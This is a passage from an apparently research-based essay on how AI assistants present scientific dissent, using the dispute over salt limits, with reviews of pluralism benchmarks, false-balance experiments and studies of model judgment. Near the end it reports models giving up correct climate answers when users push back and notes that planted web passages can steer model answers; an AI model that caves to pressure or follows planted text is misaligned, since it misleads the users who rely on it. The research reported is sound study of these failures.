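Comparing an assistant's default answer with its answer on request helps show why it leaves out the salt dissenters. If it never mentions PURE in its first answer but explains the study well when asked, it knows the study, and the developer only has to change what it volunteers. If it can't explain PURE even when asked, it needs better retrieval or training. The consensus position relies on the first case, since it leaves dissent out of the default answer on the grounds that users can ask for it.

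Kirsten and colleagues rely on an outside judge to decide which answers are valid. For physicists, they used Wikipedia's list, and a language model for names not on it. For proofs, they used published collections, and a model classified each proof by its approach without checking that it worked. This is enough to show that models repeat themselves, but it wouldn't work for questions about salt, where specialists disagree over whether the PURE researchers' answer is valid.

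### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Benchmarks of viewpoints avoid this problem by asking which views people hold, not which are correct. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, ethnicity and party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions about politics, religion, family life and similar subjects. Each participant took three questions and did three things for each:

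1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated how well the answers of eight models represented that view, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated the answer at least 4 on average. The answer's score was the share of viewpoints it covered.

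On gun control, for example, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the people who want stricter laws (61% of participants) and those with one mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six viewpoints and score 0.33. They also calculate a version weighted by group size, in which the same answer scores about 0.66. The unweighted score suits someone who wants the full range of views, and the weighted one is closer to due weight, but neither measures how much space a view gets.

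The eight models averaged 0.39, with scores ranging from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. A model that covered just one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17. When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it, the score rose only to 0.69. Newer models have replaced all eight and may score differently.

The low scores probably exaggerate how much the models left out. On the weighted measure, an answer that satisfied only the largest group would have scored 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower than that. It seems unlikely that most models regularly omitted the most popular view in America. The researchers suggest that people who share a view often disagree about whether an answer represents it, so a large group's average rating rarely reaches 4. Someone might also rate an answer below 4 because it mentions their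 view only briefly or ends with the opposing view.

In another study, models that covered more viewpoints also tended to look more politically slanted to readers, but the correlation was −0.41 across seven models and could easily be due to chance. If the pattern holds up, training a model to seem neutral could also train it to leave views out.

Surveys of this size are expensive, so the researchers tested whether a language model could predict people's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from predicting that each person would give the average of their other ratings. Its ranking of the eight models was still close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.88, but it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33 on the political questions, compared with 0.23 from people's ratings.

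OvertonBench can't help with salt. The researchers wanted questions about values, and picked most of them partly because people could answer without specialized knowledge.

### Views from Reddit, Kialo and Goodreads

Other researchers collect viewpoints from websites, which saves the cost of a survey. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, a framework that uses about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal quarrels. It splits the comments into individual opinions, groups the ones that agree and uses a language model to check which groups an answer covers.

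Its most useful finding is that models covered fewer viewpoints once users revealed their own belief. Someone who asks "Aren't the salt guidelines nonsense?" may hear fewer arguments for them than someone who asks how much salt is healthy. A test that uses only neutrally worded questions would miss this drop in coverage.

The automatic matching is a weak point. On 100 pairs of opinions and answers, the language model's judgments agreed with those of human raters 80% of the time, and most of its errors came from treating slightly different opinions on the same subject as matches. Mundada and colleagues argue that these errors affect all the tested models alike, which is a fair defense when the aim is to rank them. In a dispute like the one over salt, though, experts often disagree only about such small differences. For example, the PURE researchers accept that too much salt is harmful, but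 not that more than 2 g of sodium is.

In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) test whether models can recognize the views in a text, not whether the models' own answers include them. They took 762 arguments for and against positions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating website, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one five times in the style of Reddit comments. Models then had to count the opinions in a mixed passage, match arguments to their source or say which side a passage favored. The models tended to count too many opinions and misread passages that concede a point to a view before rejecting that view. A model that grades other models' answers might therefore count "PURE was a very large study, but its urine samples were unreliable" as support for PURE.

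*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) derives perspectives from Goodreads book reviews instead of a prepared list of opinions. It groups the reviews' sentences by topic and defines a reviewer's perspective as the mix of topics in the review, so someone who writes mostly about the plot has a different perspective from someone who writes mostly about the prose. Some models came close to the full spread of human perspectives but still underrepresented the rarer ones. A similar method might produce a draft list of the positions in a scientific field from its journal articles, although specialists would have to correct it.

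A model's coverage is hard to judge without knowing how well people would do. Majer and colleagues compared the models' reviews with an equal number of human reviews they had set aside, and Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, made a similar comparison for ideas. They collected people's ideas for using everyday objects, such as a rope, and checked what share had a close match in a second set of ideas. Another group of people of the same size had close matches for 89%, which is a fairer benchmark for models than 100%. Five fairly small open models averaged 35% and did worst on the most unusual ideas.

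### Who supplies the list

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends checking who supplied and validated the views in such a benchmark before using it. The public did both in nearly every case. This is true even of VITAL, a health benchmark, which *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes as a set of questions on healthcare, public health and the environment from international opinion surveys.

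The main exception is PerspectiveBench, which Kim and Kim (2026) describe in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*. They drew explanations from peer-reviewed textbooks in physics, biology and history, then asked models for only one kind, such as the economic causes of Rome's fall. On the simplest questions, most models gave over 90% of the explanations that fitted the request, but about half of what they gave did not fit. Giving the models documents that contained only the right explanations barely helped on those questions.

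| Test | Who supplied the views | Would the PURE researchers' view count? |
|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | A sample of Americans | No, it asks about values |
| PluralEval | Reddit users | Only if a commenter raised it |
| PERSPECTRA | Users of a debating site | Only if a user raised it |
| Latent perspectives | Book reviewers | No |
| VITAL | People who answered surveys | Only if a survey asked about it |
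| PerspectiveBench | Textbook authors | Only if the textbook covered it |

The public is the right source of views on gun control, which is largely a question of what people value, but not on sodium. An assistant that scored well on a public list of views about salt might repeat the popular error about sea salt and omit the dissenting experts.

### A test with positions from specialists

A test for scientific disputes could borrow from most of these projects. It might work like this:

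1. A panel of specialists, with dissenters among them, lists the positions on a question. A position qualifies if specialists hold it, have published evidence for it and answer their critics.
2. The defenders of each position write a short statement of it, so that their opponents don't define it for them.
3. A wider survey of specialists estimates how much support each position has.
4. The panel also lists fringe claims and common errors, such as the one about sea salt.
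5. Researchers put the question to the assistant about 20 times, because answers vary. They also try versions in which the user reveals a belief, and a follow-up that asks whether any researchers disagree.

Trained readers would then give every answer four scores:

- **Inclusion:** the share of the listed positions that the answer mentions.
- **Accuracy:** the share of those mentioned that it describes in a way their defenders would accept.
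- **Stated support:** how close the answer comes to the survey when it says how many specialists hold a view.
- **Fringe claims:** the number it presents as credible. Mentioning one in order to reject it wouldn't count.

These scores should not be added together, because people who disagree about what an assistant should do would weight them differently. A supporter of the consensus position wouldn't mind a low score for inclusion in the first answer but would care a lot about accuracy after the follow-up. Someone who wants the full range of views would object to a low inclusion score however well the assistant handled the follow-up. The fringe score is needed in any case, because without it an assistant could do well by listing everything it finds.

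### Scoring the four salt answers

The sample answers to the salt question, one for each position on what an assistant should do, show how this would work. Suppose the panel lists the four views in the full-range answer: the official limits, the American Heart Association's 1.5 g, the view that nobody knows whether going below 2.3 g helps, and the PURE researchers' 3 to 5 g.

| Sample answer | Words | Views included | Stated support |
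|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | 82 | 1 of 4 | None |
| Due weight | 142 | 3 of 4 | "A minority" for PURE |
| Assistant's own judgment | 161 | 3 of 4 | "Some researchers" for PURE |
| Full range | 209 | 4 of 4 | Given for three views |

None of the answers contains a fringe claim. The third would probably lose a mark for accuracy because it overstates the dissenters' view. It describes them as believing that less than 3 g is "dangerous", but they reported a higher risk at low intakes and think too little sodium may do harm. The answer also gives none of their reasons.

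The inclusion scores are less reliable than they look because they depend on what counts as a separate view and what counts as including it. The due weight answer says that trials haven't shown whether going from moderate to low intake prevents heart attacks. A generous reader would count that as the view that nobody knows, but a strict one would say it describes a gap in the evidence rather than anyone's opinion, and would credit the answer with only two of the four views. If the panel treated the 1.5 g target as a variant of the majority view, the same answer could score three out of three. The panel would have to settle such cases before anyone saw the answers.

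An answer's claims about how much support each view has would be the hardest part to score, because nobody seems to have surveyed sodium researchers on these four views. Until somebody does, a reader can check only that an answer doesn't call the PURE researchers a majority or a fringe group.

Language models could do some of the scoring, but only after researchers have checked them against specialists on the same dispute. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* advises particular care with views unfamiliar to the judging model, as minority expert positions often are. It would also help to ask several specialists to each write a 200-word answer before they see the list. If they mention only two or three of the four views, an assistant that does the same is doing about as well as could be expected.

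The cost seems manageable. If ten specialists each spent three hours on each of 100 disputes, the work would take 3,000 hours and cost $600,000 at $200 an hour, plus the surveys and scoring. The panel would have to update the lists as evidence came in, because a good trial comparing 2 g with 3 g could remove a view from the salt list within a year. It would also have to keep some of the questions secret so that a company couldn't train its model to recite four views on salt while still leaving out dissenters on other topics.

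## Whether mentioning a minority view misleads readers

An answer can describe the salt dispute accurately and still mislead readers. Someone who reads the official case and then the PURE researchers' case may conclude that specialists are evenly divided, even if they have just read otherwise.

Experiments mostly confirm that a dissenting comment makes experts seem more divided than they are. Its effect on readers' own beliefs is less certain. Stating clearly where most experts stand seems to limit the harm, as does replying directly to the dissenters. Few of these experiments involve AI assistants, and none seems to compare answers that give one view of an ongoing scientific dispute with answers that give several.

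### Koehler's experiment with economists

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, recruited 402 Americans online and gave each one of four statements about economics. The University of Chicago's panel of economists, the one that voted on rent control, had voted on all four, and every participant saw the panel's results.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
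|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Labels identified each comment as an example from one side.

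Koehler then asked how much the economists agreed, how likely two of them chosen at random were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement. The percentages nearly give away the answers. For the carbon tax, the chance that two economists share an opinion is about

$$0.93^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 0.87,$$

and for the minimum wage it is about 0.35.

People who read the comments saw less agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the panel was nearly unanimous, and were less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those two to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the other two statements, where the panel was divided. Perceived agreement was about the same whether the percentages came before or after the comments. Even mild dissent lowered perceived agreement. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares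 called the idea "probably a good policy" and objected only that some people would lose.

The effect was modest. In three similar experiments, Koehler measured how clearly people distinguished acclaimed films from mediocre ones. Some people saw only a count of all the reviews, while others also saw excerpts from the best and worst review. In two experiments, people who saw the excerpts distinguished the films less clearly, by 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations. In the third, people had to rate each excerpt first, which made them read it, and the reduction was 0.59. Even then, they gave the acclaimed films an average of 84 out of 100, compared with 89 from people who saw only the count.

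An answer that begins "About 85% of specialists support the official salt limit and 15% don't" and then gives each side's argument has the same elements as Koehler's carbon tax page. Readers would probably think the specialists were more divided than they are, even if the percentages were exactly right and both arguments were fair. Koehler suggests several possible reasons. Readers may forget that somebody picked the dissenter for disagreeing, two comments may suggest two equally large groups, or the conflict may simply make people unsure.

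The two economists' comments on Koehler's page were about equally long, and neither economist answered the other. An assistant can give one view more space and include each side's reply. Koehler also focused on what people thought about the experts rather than what they believed about carbon taxes.

### Wording that reduces the distortion

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) and the psychologist David Rapp found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view was also presented. Whether the contrarian was an expert made no difference. But people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence did not lower their estimates, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the science. The statement emphasized the broad agreement among experts, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change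 Reporting* (2021).

This result may be compatible with Koehler's, even though his readers had exact percentages and the comments still misled them. Koehler compared percentages plus comments with percentages alone. Imundo and Rapp found that a consensus statement can offset a contrarian's effect on readers, which is a less demanding test. An answer with a clear consensus statement and both arguments may therefore leave readers better informed than before, but with a less accurate idea of the split among experts than the statement alone would have given them.

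Calling someone a minority voice may not be enough to keep readers from being misled. Koehler cites a study in which describing an expert as "one of the few who disagrees" didn't entirely remove the effect of false balance. Describing the evidence doesn't necessarily show readers how many experts accept it, either. In *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, an experiment on medicinal cannabis, a message that 97% of scientists agreed raised people's estimates of agreement by about 6 percentage points. A message about the evidence left those estimates unchanged, though it made people more inclined to say a consensus existed.

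*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested other remedies on 887 people, nearly all German university students. They read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television debate in which a science denier attacked the vaccine. On average, they thought worse of the vaccine afterward. The second and third experiments varied three features of the program. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, roughly converted from the paper's test statistics. Each range covers attitudes, confidence in the vaccine and willingness to get it.

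| Feature of the program | Size of the difference |
|---|---|
| A science advocate replies to the denier | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Viewers read a warning about false balance first | 0.11 to 0.39 |
| Five advocates face one denier, instead of three against three | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The reply reduced the damage most. The warning also helped, though its effect on general attitudes was unclear in the third experiment. Outnumbering the denier made only small differences that could be due to chance, even when all the guests spoke. About four in five students could recall the exact numbers on each side.

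That last result casts some doubt on the due weight position, which relies on the amount of space to show how much support a view has. The experiment varied the number of speakers, not the number of words, so it isn't a direct test. Still, if viewers don't adjust their judgment when they see five people facing one, readers probably won't infer much about a view's support from the length of a paragraph. A reply to the PURE researchers' argument should help readers more than three extra sentences of official advice.

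The denier in these videos used conspiracy theories and demanded impossible standards of safety, and a good scientific objection is harder to rebut. But the students had no prior opinion about the invented disease, and most people have none about the J-curve, so new arguments may also sway readers of an answer about salt fairly easily.

### The gateway belief model

A mistaken idea of what experts think matters more if it changes people's own beliefs. According to the gateway belief model, learning about a scientific consensus leads people to accept the finding, worry more about the problem and finally support action on it.

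*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,527 people, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Reading this raised their estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the comparison group. Their own beliefs about climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would put the average reader above 52% to 54% of that group. The message had no direct effect on support for public action.

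So people's beliefs moved between an eighth and a fifth as far as their estimates of the consensus did. If mentioning a dissenter lowered perceived agreement by a quarter of a standard deviation, readers' own beliefs would shift by about 0.05 standard deviations through this change alone, which hardly anyone would notice. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, falsely balanced articles about climate change lowered people's estimates of the consensus by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but had no statistically significant effect on their acceptance of global warming or support for climate policy. The dissenter's argument can also persuade people directly, as happened with the vaccine debate.

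Critics doubt the later steps of the model. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* reanalyzed a well-known American experiment and objected that people who had read the consensus message didn't differ significantly from the others in their own beliefs or their support for action. The dispute turns partly on statistics. In its simplest form, the model estimates the effect on support as

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b,$$

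where $a$ is how far the message moves perceived consensus and $b$ is how strongly perceived consensus goes together with support. The experiment randomizes only who gets the message, so it establishes $a$ but not $b$. People who already worry about the climate may assume for that reason that scientists agree with them, and $b$ would then look like an effect when it isn't one.

*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model (2025)* combined nine studies with 12,975 people and did find that consensus messages increased support for action. It probably doesn't fully answer that objection, because it estimates the whole chain of links. On vaccines, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that consensus messages raised perceived agreement by around 10 percentage points, but found no causal evidence that they affected support for vaccination.

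People might also just repeat the number they have read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* treats every answer at or near 97% as mere memory and still finds that the message improved people's estimates. Such messages also don't seem to backfire overall, although Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) acknowledge in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* that some conservatives may resist them.

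There is good evidence that consensus statements correct people's idea of what experts think, fair evidence that they shift people's own beliefs slightly, and weak evidence that they change what people do. An assistant that gives only the WHO's salt limit is therefore unlikely to change many readers' diets.

Readers may also trust a consensus more than they should. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion when all the sources relied on a single original source as when the sources were independent. An answer that lists ten health agencies supporting the official salt limit could therefore persuade people more than it should if most of the agencies relied on the same reviews.

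### Experiments with AI answers

Users can ask an assistant their own questions, which changes the views they see. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a disputed policy, such as forgiving student debt, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a now outdated OpenAI model. Both tools drew on the same balanced collection of documents, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral.

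Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions than people who used the search page. The share of their queries favoring their existing view exceeded the share opposing it by 15 to 16 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for search users. Afterward, they also showed a larger gap in agreement between a new article on their own side and one on the other side. Adding source links made no difference. But chatbot users' stated opinions barely changed, and their essays were no more one-sided than search users' essays.

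In a second experiment, some people got a chatbot biased toward their own opinion, and the gap in their queries grew to 43 points. People who got a chatbot biased against their opinion had a gap of 12 points, about the same as with a neutral chatbot. They wrote more balanced essays, but their opinions hardly changed.

So a balanced answer can't do much for someone who asks only about one side. For example, a person who loves salty food may ask an assistant why low-salt diets are dangerous. In the PluralEval tests, language models also covered fewer viewpoints after a user revealed a belief. However, Sharma and colleagues chose questions about policy, and people tend to have firmer opinions on policy than on sodium.

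A much larger experiment was more favorable to AI search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble (2026)* analyzes 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. Some saw an AI answer with links to up to five articles above the ordinary results. The study reports that AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased the information they had in common. It concerns what people read, not what they concluded, and every article came from the same newspaper.

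The tone of an answer also affects readers. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed their beliefs most. After responses that expressed low confidence, people more often moved in the opposite direction, frequently because they had misread which side the response took. A sentence about salt such as "Some research suggests that lower intakes might not be beneficial" could easily have this effect. An assistant should state which way the evidence on salt points and what is uncertain about it.

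In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults check climate claims with ChatGPT. How credible they found its responses depended mainly on their own characteristics. People who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, were already familiar with ChatGPT or were younger tended to trust the responses more. Responses with richer content and a more positive tone also seemed more credible, but these are correlations, and the study didn't compare responses that gave one view with responses that gave several.

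Assistants don't seem to lose users' trust by presenting several views. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots (2026)*, a small experiment with about 80 people, participants gave a balanced chatbot an average trust rating of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that supported their opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it.

### When readers discover what an answer left out

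Leaving the dissent out avoids the distortion that Koehler found, but readers who come across the PURE study later may trust the assistant less. No experiment seems to have tested this with an AI assistant, so the evidence is indirect.

The closest test is an experiment that the psychologists Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published in 1953. Students heard a radio program arguing that the Soviet Union was years away from producing atomic bombs in large numbers. One version gave only the supporting arguments, while another also mentioned the opposing ones. Both worked about equally well at first. A week later, some students heard a program that argued the opposite. Among them, a net 2% of those who had heard the one-sided version had moved toward its conclusion, compared with 61% of those who had heard the two-sided version.

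Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2021, when they gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust.

A reader who loses trust in one answer could also come to distrust the assistant's other answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities (2026)* reports that an assistant was less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. A reader who suspects that an assistant omitted a study about sodium to protect official advice might react in much the same way, even though that omission isn't political bias.

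These findings support mentioning a dissenting view that readers are likely to encounter elsewhere, but the case is weaker for an obscure objection that few of them would otherwise hear of.

### How to write the salt answer

Most of the research on false balance is tilted toward the consensus position because it studies climate change and vaccines, where the dissenters are wrong. These studies therefore count anyone the dissenters persuade as harmed, and they can't show a benefit from hearing the minority view. The calculation for the consensus position depended on how much more often readers side with the minority when it is right than when it is wrong, which none of the experiments here measures. Researchers could measure this by disguising old disputes, including some the minority won, such as the one over whether COVID-19 was airborne, and testing which wording best helps readers tell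 when the minority was right.

Until then, the evidence suggests mentioning the PURE researchers briefly, answering their argument at once and finishing with where most specialists stand and why. An assistant might write:

> If you eat a lot of salty food, cutting down will probably do you good. The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 5 g of salt (2 g of sodium) a day, about half of what the average adult eats. A minority of researchers think that 3 to 5 g of sodium a day is safe and that eating less may be harmful. But their main study estimated each person's intake from one urine sample. When other researchers collected several full-day samples from each person, they found that heart disease became steadily more common as sodium intake rose. No large trial has tested whether cutting sodium from 3 g to 2 g a day prevents heart attacks. Most specialists still support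 the official limits, because salt raises blood pressure and the better measurements also favor eating less of it. If you have a medical condition or take regular medication, your doctor can advise you on a suitable limit.

This answer is similar to the due weight answer. Both mention the weakness of the urine samples, but only this one says outright that most specialists support the limits. It gives no percentage because no survey is available. It puts the consensus statement after the dissent, as in Imundo and Rapp's experiments, though Koehler's results suggest that the order matters little.

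The full-range answer is a riskier default because it lists four views and includes a response only to the last. It would probably mislead readers less if it gave the main objection to each view. The consensus answer gives the clearest impression of agreement, but it doesn't prepare readers for the PURE study.

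## Whether an assistant can tell credible dissent from fringe claims

To mention the PURE researchers but leave out the lemon cure, an assistant has to tell credible dissent from a fringe claim. This is easier than deciding whether the researchers are right. An assistant can search for qualified specialists and published evidence, but judging whether the J-curve is real depends on statistics and urine chemistry.

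Current assistants can probably do the first task on well-studied questions, although no study seems to have tested exactly that. They are much less reliable at the second, and some drop a correct answer when a user objects.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Laypeople have always had to choose between experts whose arguments they can't fully follow. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence they can use:

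1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. their credentials, and what people who can judge expertise think of them
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

When two experts disagree, a layperson usually can't check their premises but can notice whether one answers the other's objections. Even then, the expert who answers more quickly may just be better at debating.

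Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Almost nobody can check an astronomer's calculation of a future eclipse, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. An astronomer who has been right about twenty eclipses deserves some trust about the next one.

A dissenter's track record has to be in the subject under dispute. Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the Nobel Peace Prize, and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C helped cancer patients live longer. Two randomized trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. An assistant that judged only by fame and past success would have rated him above nearly all the cancer specialists who disagreed with him.

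### Ten experts who copy one

Suppose a specialist endorses 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. She is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Someone who gave a claim even odds of being true should raise them to 4 to 1, an 80% chance, after she endorses it.

Ten colleagues then endorse the claim too. If each has judged it separately and is as good as she is, each multiplies the odds by another four, and the total passes four million to one. But suppose the ten repeat whatever she says. Once she has endorsed the claim, they are certain to endorse it whether it is true or false, so each of them multiplies the odds by 1:

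$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\left(\frac{1}{1}\right)^{10}=4.$$

The odds are still 4 to 1, exactly as if nobody had followed her.

Most real specialists fall somewhere in between. Perhaps the ten check her work but miss many of the flaws, so that each agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong. Each agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 1.5, and all ten together multiply them by about 58. Even careless checks can add up to strong evidence, provided the checkers don't all miss the same flaw.

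In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about experts who aren't independent doesn't always hold. For example, a family doctor who copies a cardiologist's advice on salt may have picked her because her earlier advice worked, in which case his choice is some evidence that she is good.

An assistant should trace a claim back to the people who examined the evidence. Twenty health sites that repeat the WHO's salt limit add little to the WHO's own support for it. Likewise, the dissenters Mente, O'Donnell and Yusuf worked on the same study, so an assistant should treat them as closer to one independent source than three.

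### The salt dissenters and the lemon cure

| Evidence | Salt dissenters | People who say lemons cure cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | They publish data and answer critics, but measured sodium poorly | They have no trials in patients |
| Agreement | A minority of specialists | Almost no specialists |
| Credentials | Senior researchers who publish in leading journals | Usually none in cancer research |
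| Interests | Drug companies helped fund PURE | Some sell a product |
| Track record | Strong on heart disease, mixed on salt | None |

Each side's interests are of limited help in judging credibility in the salt dispute. Some of PURE's funders sell blood pressure drugs, but it is hard to say which result they would have preferred. Campbell and Cappuccio have campaigned for salt reduction for years, so they have reputations at stake. The dissenters' track record is mixed. Yusuf has led major trials of heart drugs, but the J-curve mostly disappeared when other researchers measured sodium more accurately.

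A layperson can use the five kinds of evidence to clearly separate the salt dissenters from the lemon cure without understanding the Kawasaki equation, but not to establish who is right about salt. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that this limit is general. Such criteria can guide people toward better experts, but using them to settle a dispute takes expertise that a layperson lacks. For instance, a layperson can see that the PURE researchers answered their critics about blood pressure, but has to know what goes into the Kawasaki equation to spot the weakness in the answer.

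An assistant using these criteria can also undervalue a newcomer. In 1983 Barry Marshall was a trainee doctor with little track record, and few specialists thought bacteria caused ulcers. But he and Warren had described their bacterium in *The Lancet*, and other laboratories could look for it. An assistant would have been right to call their view credible, though it couldn't have known from outward signs that the view was correct.

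### ChatGPT and ten fringe physics papers

Some papers look scientific, but hardly any specialist takes them seriously. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) demonstrated what can happen when a model relies on such papers, using gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant as their two topics. The fine-structure constant is a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism, and no accepted theory explains it.

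Two physicists put the same questions to standard ChatGPT 5.1 and to a version told to treat ten papers on each topic as authoritative, then marked the answers out of ten. The papers came from viXra, an online archive of alternative theories, whose authors are usually qualified and write in the normal style of a physics paper.

The two physicists gave standard ChatGPT between 6 and 10 for its answers about the fine-structure constant. When asked whether a mathematical formula could express the constant, it answered that no valid one exists. The fringe version offered several formulas, and both physicists gave it zero. On whether gravitational waves exist, the standard version scored 7 and 9, while the fringe version scored 1 and 0 for answering that they are real but aren't ripples in spacetime. The fringe version's answers were fluent and detailed, and Collins and colleagues see no reason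 to think a non-specialist would doubt them.

The physicists had also picked the papers and written the questions, so they weren't marking blind. A bigger limitation is that the model was told to trust the papers. Its low marks show that it followed instructions, not that it can't recognize fringe work. A direct test would mix the ten papers with ten ordinary ones, remove the names and ask the model which ones specialists would take seriously.

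Collins and colleagues argue that a professional scientist has to know what not to read as well as what to read. Scientists learn this through years of face-to-face contact with other specialists, and it lets them reject most fringe papers easily. A model has only text. On this account, it usually gives the mainstream answer because the mainstream dominates the web in technical subjects, not because it has identified flaws in the alternatives.

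If that is right, models should do worse on questions that hardly anyone has written about. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up an invented discovery, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models flagged this. None pointed out that the merger's frequency would be too low for the detector to pick up.

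An assistant that habitually follows the mainstream also can't distinguish PURE from a viXra paper, since both contradict the mainstream view. It can distinguish them by how much criticism each has received. Specialists have written many replies to PURE and have mostly ignored viXra, so a published rebuttal counts in a dissenter's favor, even though it disputes the dissenter's claim.

Newer models are probably more capable than the argument implies, since a model that only repeated text from the web couldn't have disproved Erdős's conjecture. But being good at proofs is only weak evidence that a model can judge diet studies well.

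### What evidence models find convincing

In an early test, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two web passages that disagreed, for example about whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which one the answer followed. They then edited the passages to see what changed. Adding scientific references or rewriting a passage in a neutral tone made no difference or made the models less likely to follow it. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made them considerably more likely to follow it, and someone planting a web page to influence answers could exploit this.

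The models may have been right to ignore the references, which a language model had added for the experiment and which didn't make the claims any truer. The five tested models, all now obsolete, also had to answer yes or no without seeing web addresses or publication dates, so they lacked most of the evidence on Goldman's list.

Wan and colleagues also found that when they asked models to rate how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with which passages the models followed. This finding is worth retesting. If it still holds, asking an assistant what it thinks of the PURE study won't reveal how much the study influences its answers about salt.

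Later models usually give the accepted answers but are weaker at interpreting evidence. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models for *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, a report they released in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but the best scored only 71% to 77% when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. Such a gap would follow from Collins and colleagues' argument, although the second task may simply be harder for people too. Similarly, Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models* describes a study suggesting that organizations using AI against climate misinformation need experts to guide the models' training.

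Models do worst when they have to judge new research. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done hardly better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

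Proposals are harder to judge than finished studies, which have results and often published replies. The two proposals in a pair may also be close in quality, whereas PURE and the lemon cure are far apart, so these results don't show that models would confuse those two. They do cast doubt on whether an assistant could weigh two serious bodies of research and tell which specialists are right. The position that an assistant should judge the evidence itself depends on that ability.

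### When a user disagrees

For the same UNESCO report, researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, then cited made-up evidence. Every model gave up some correct answers. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

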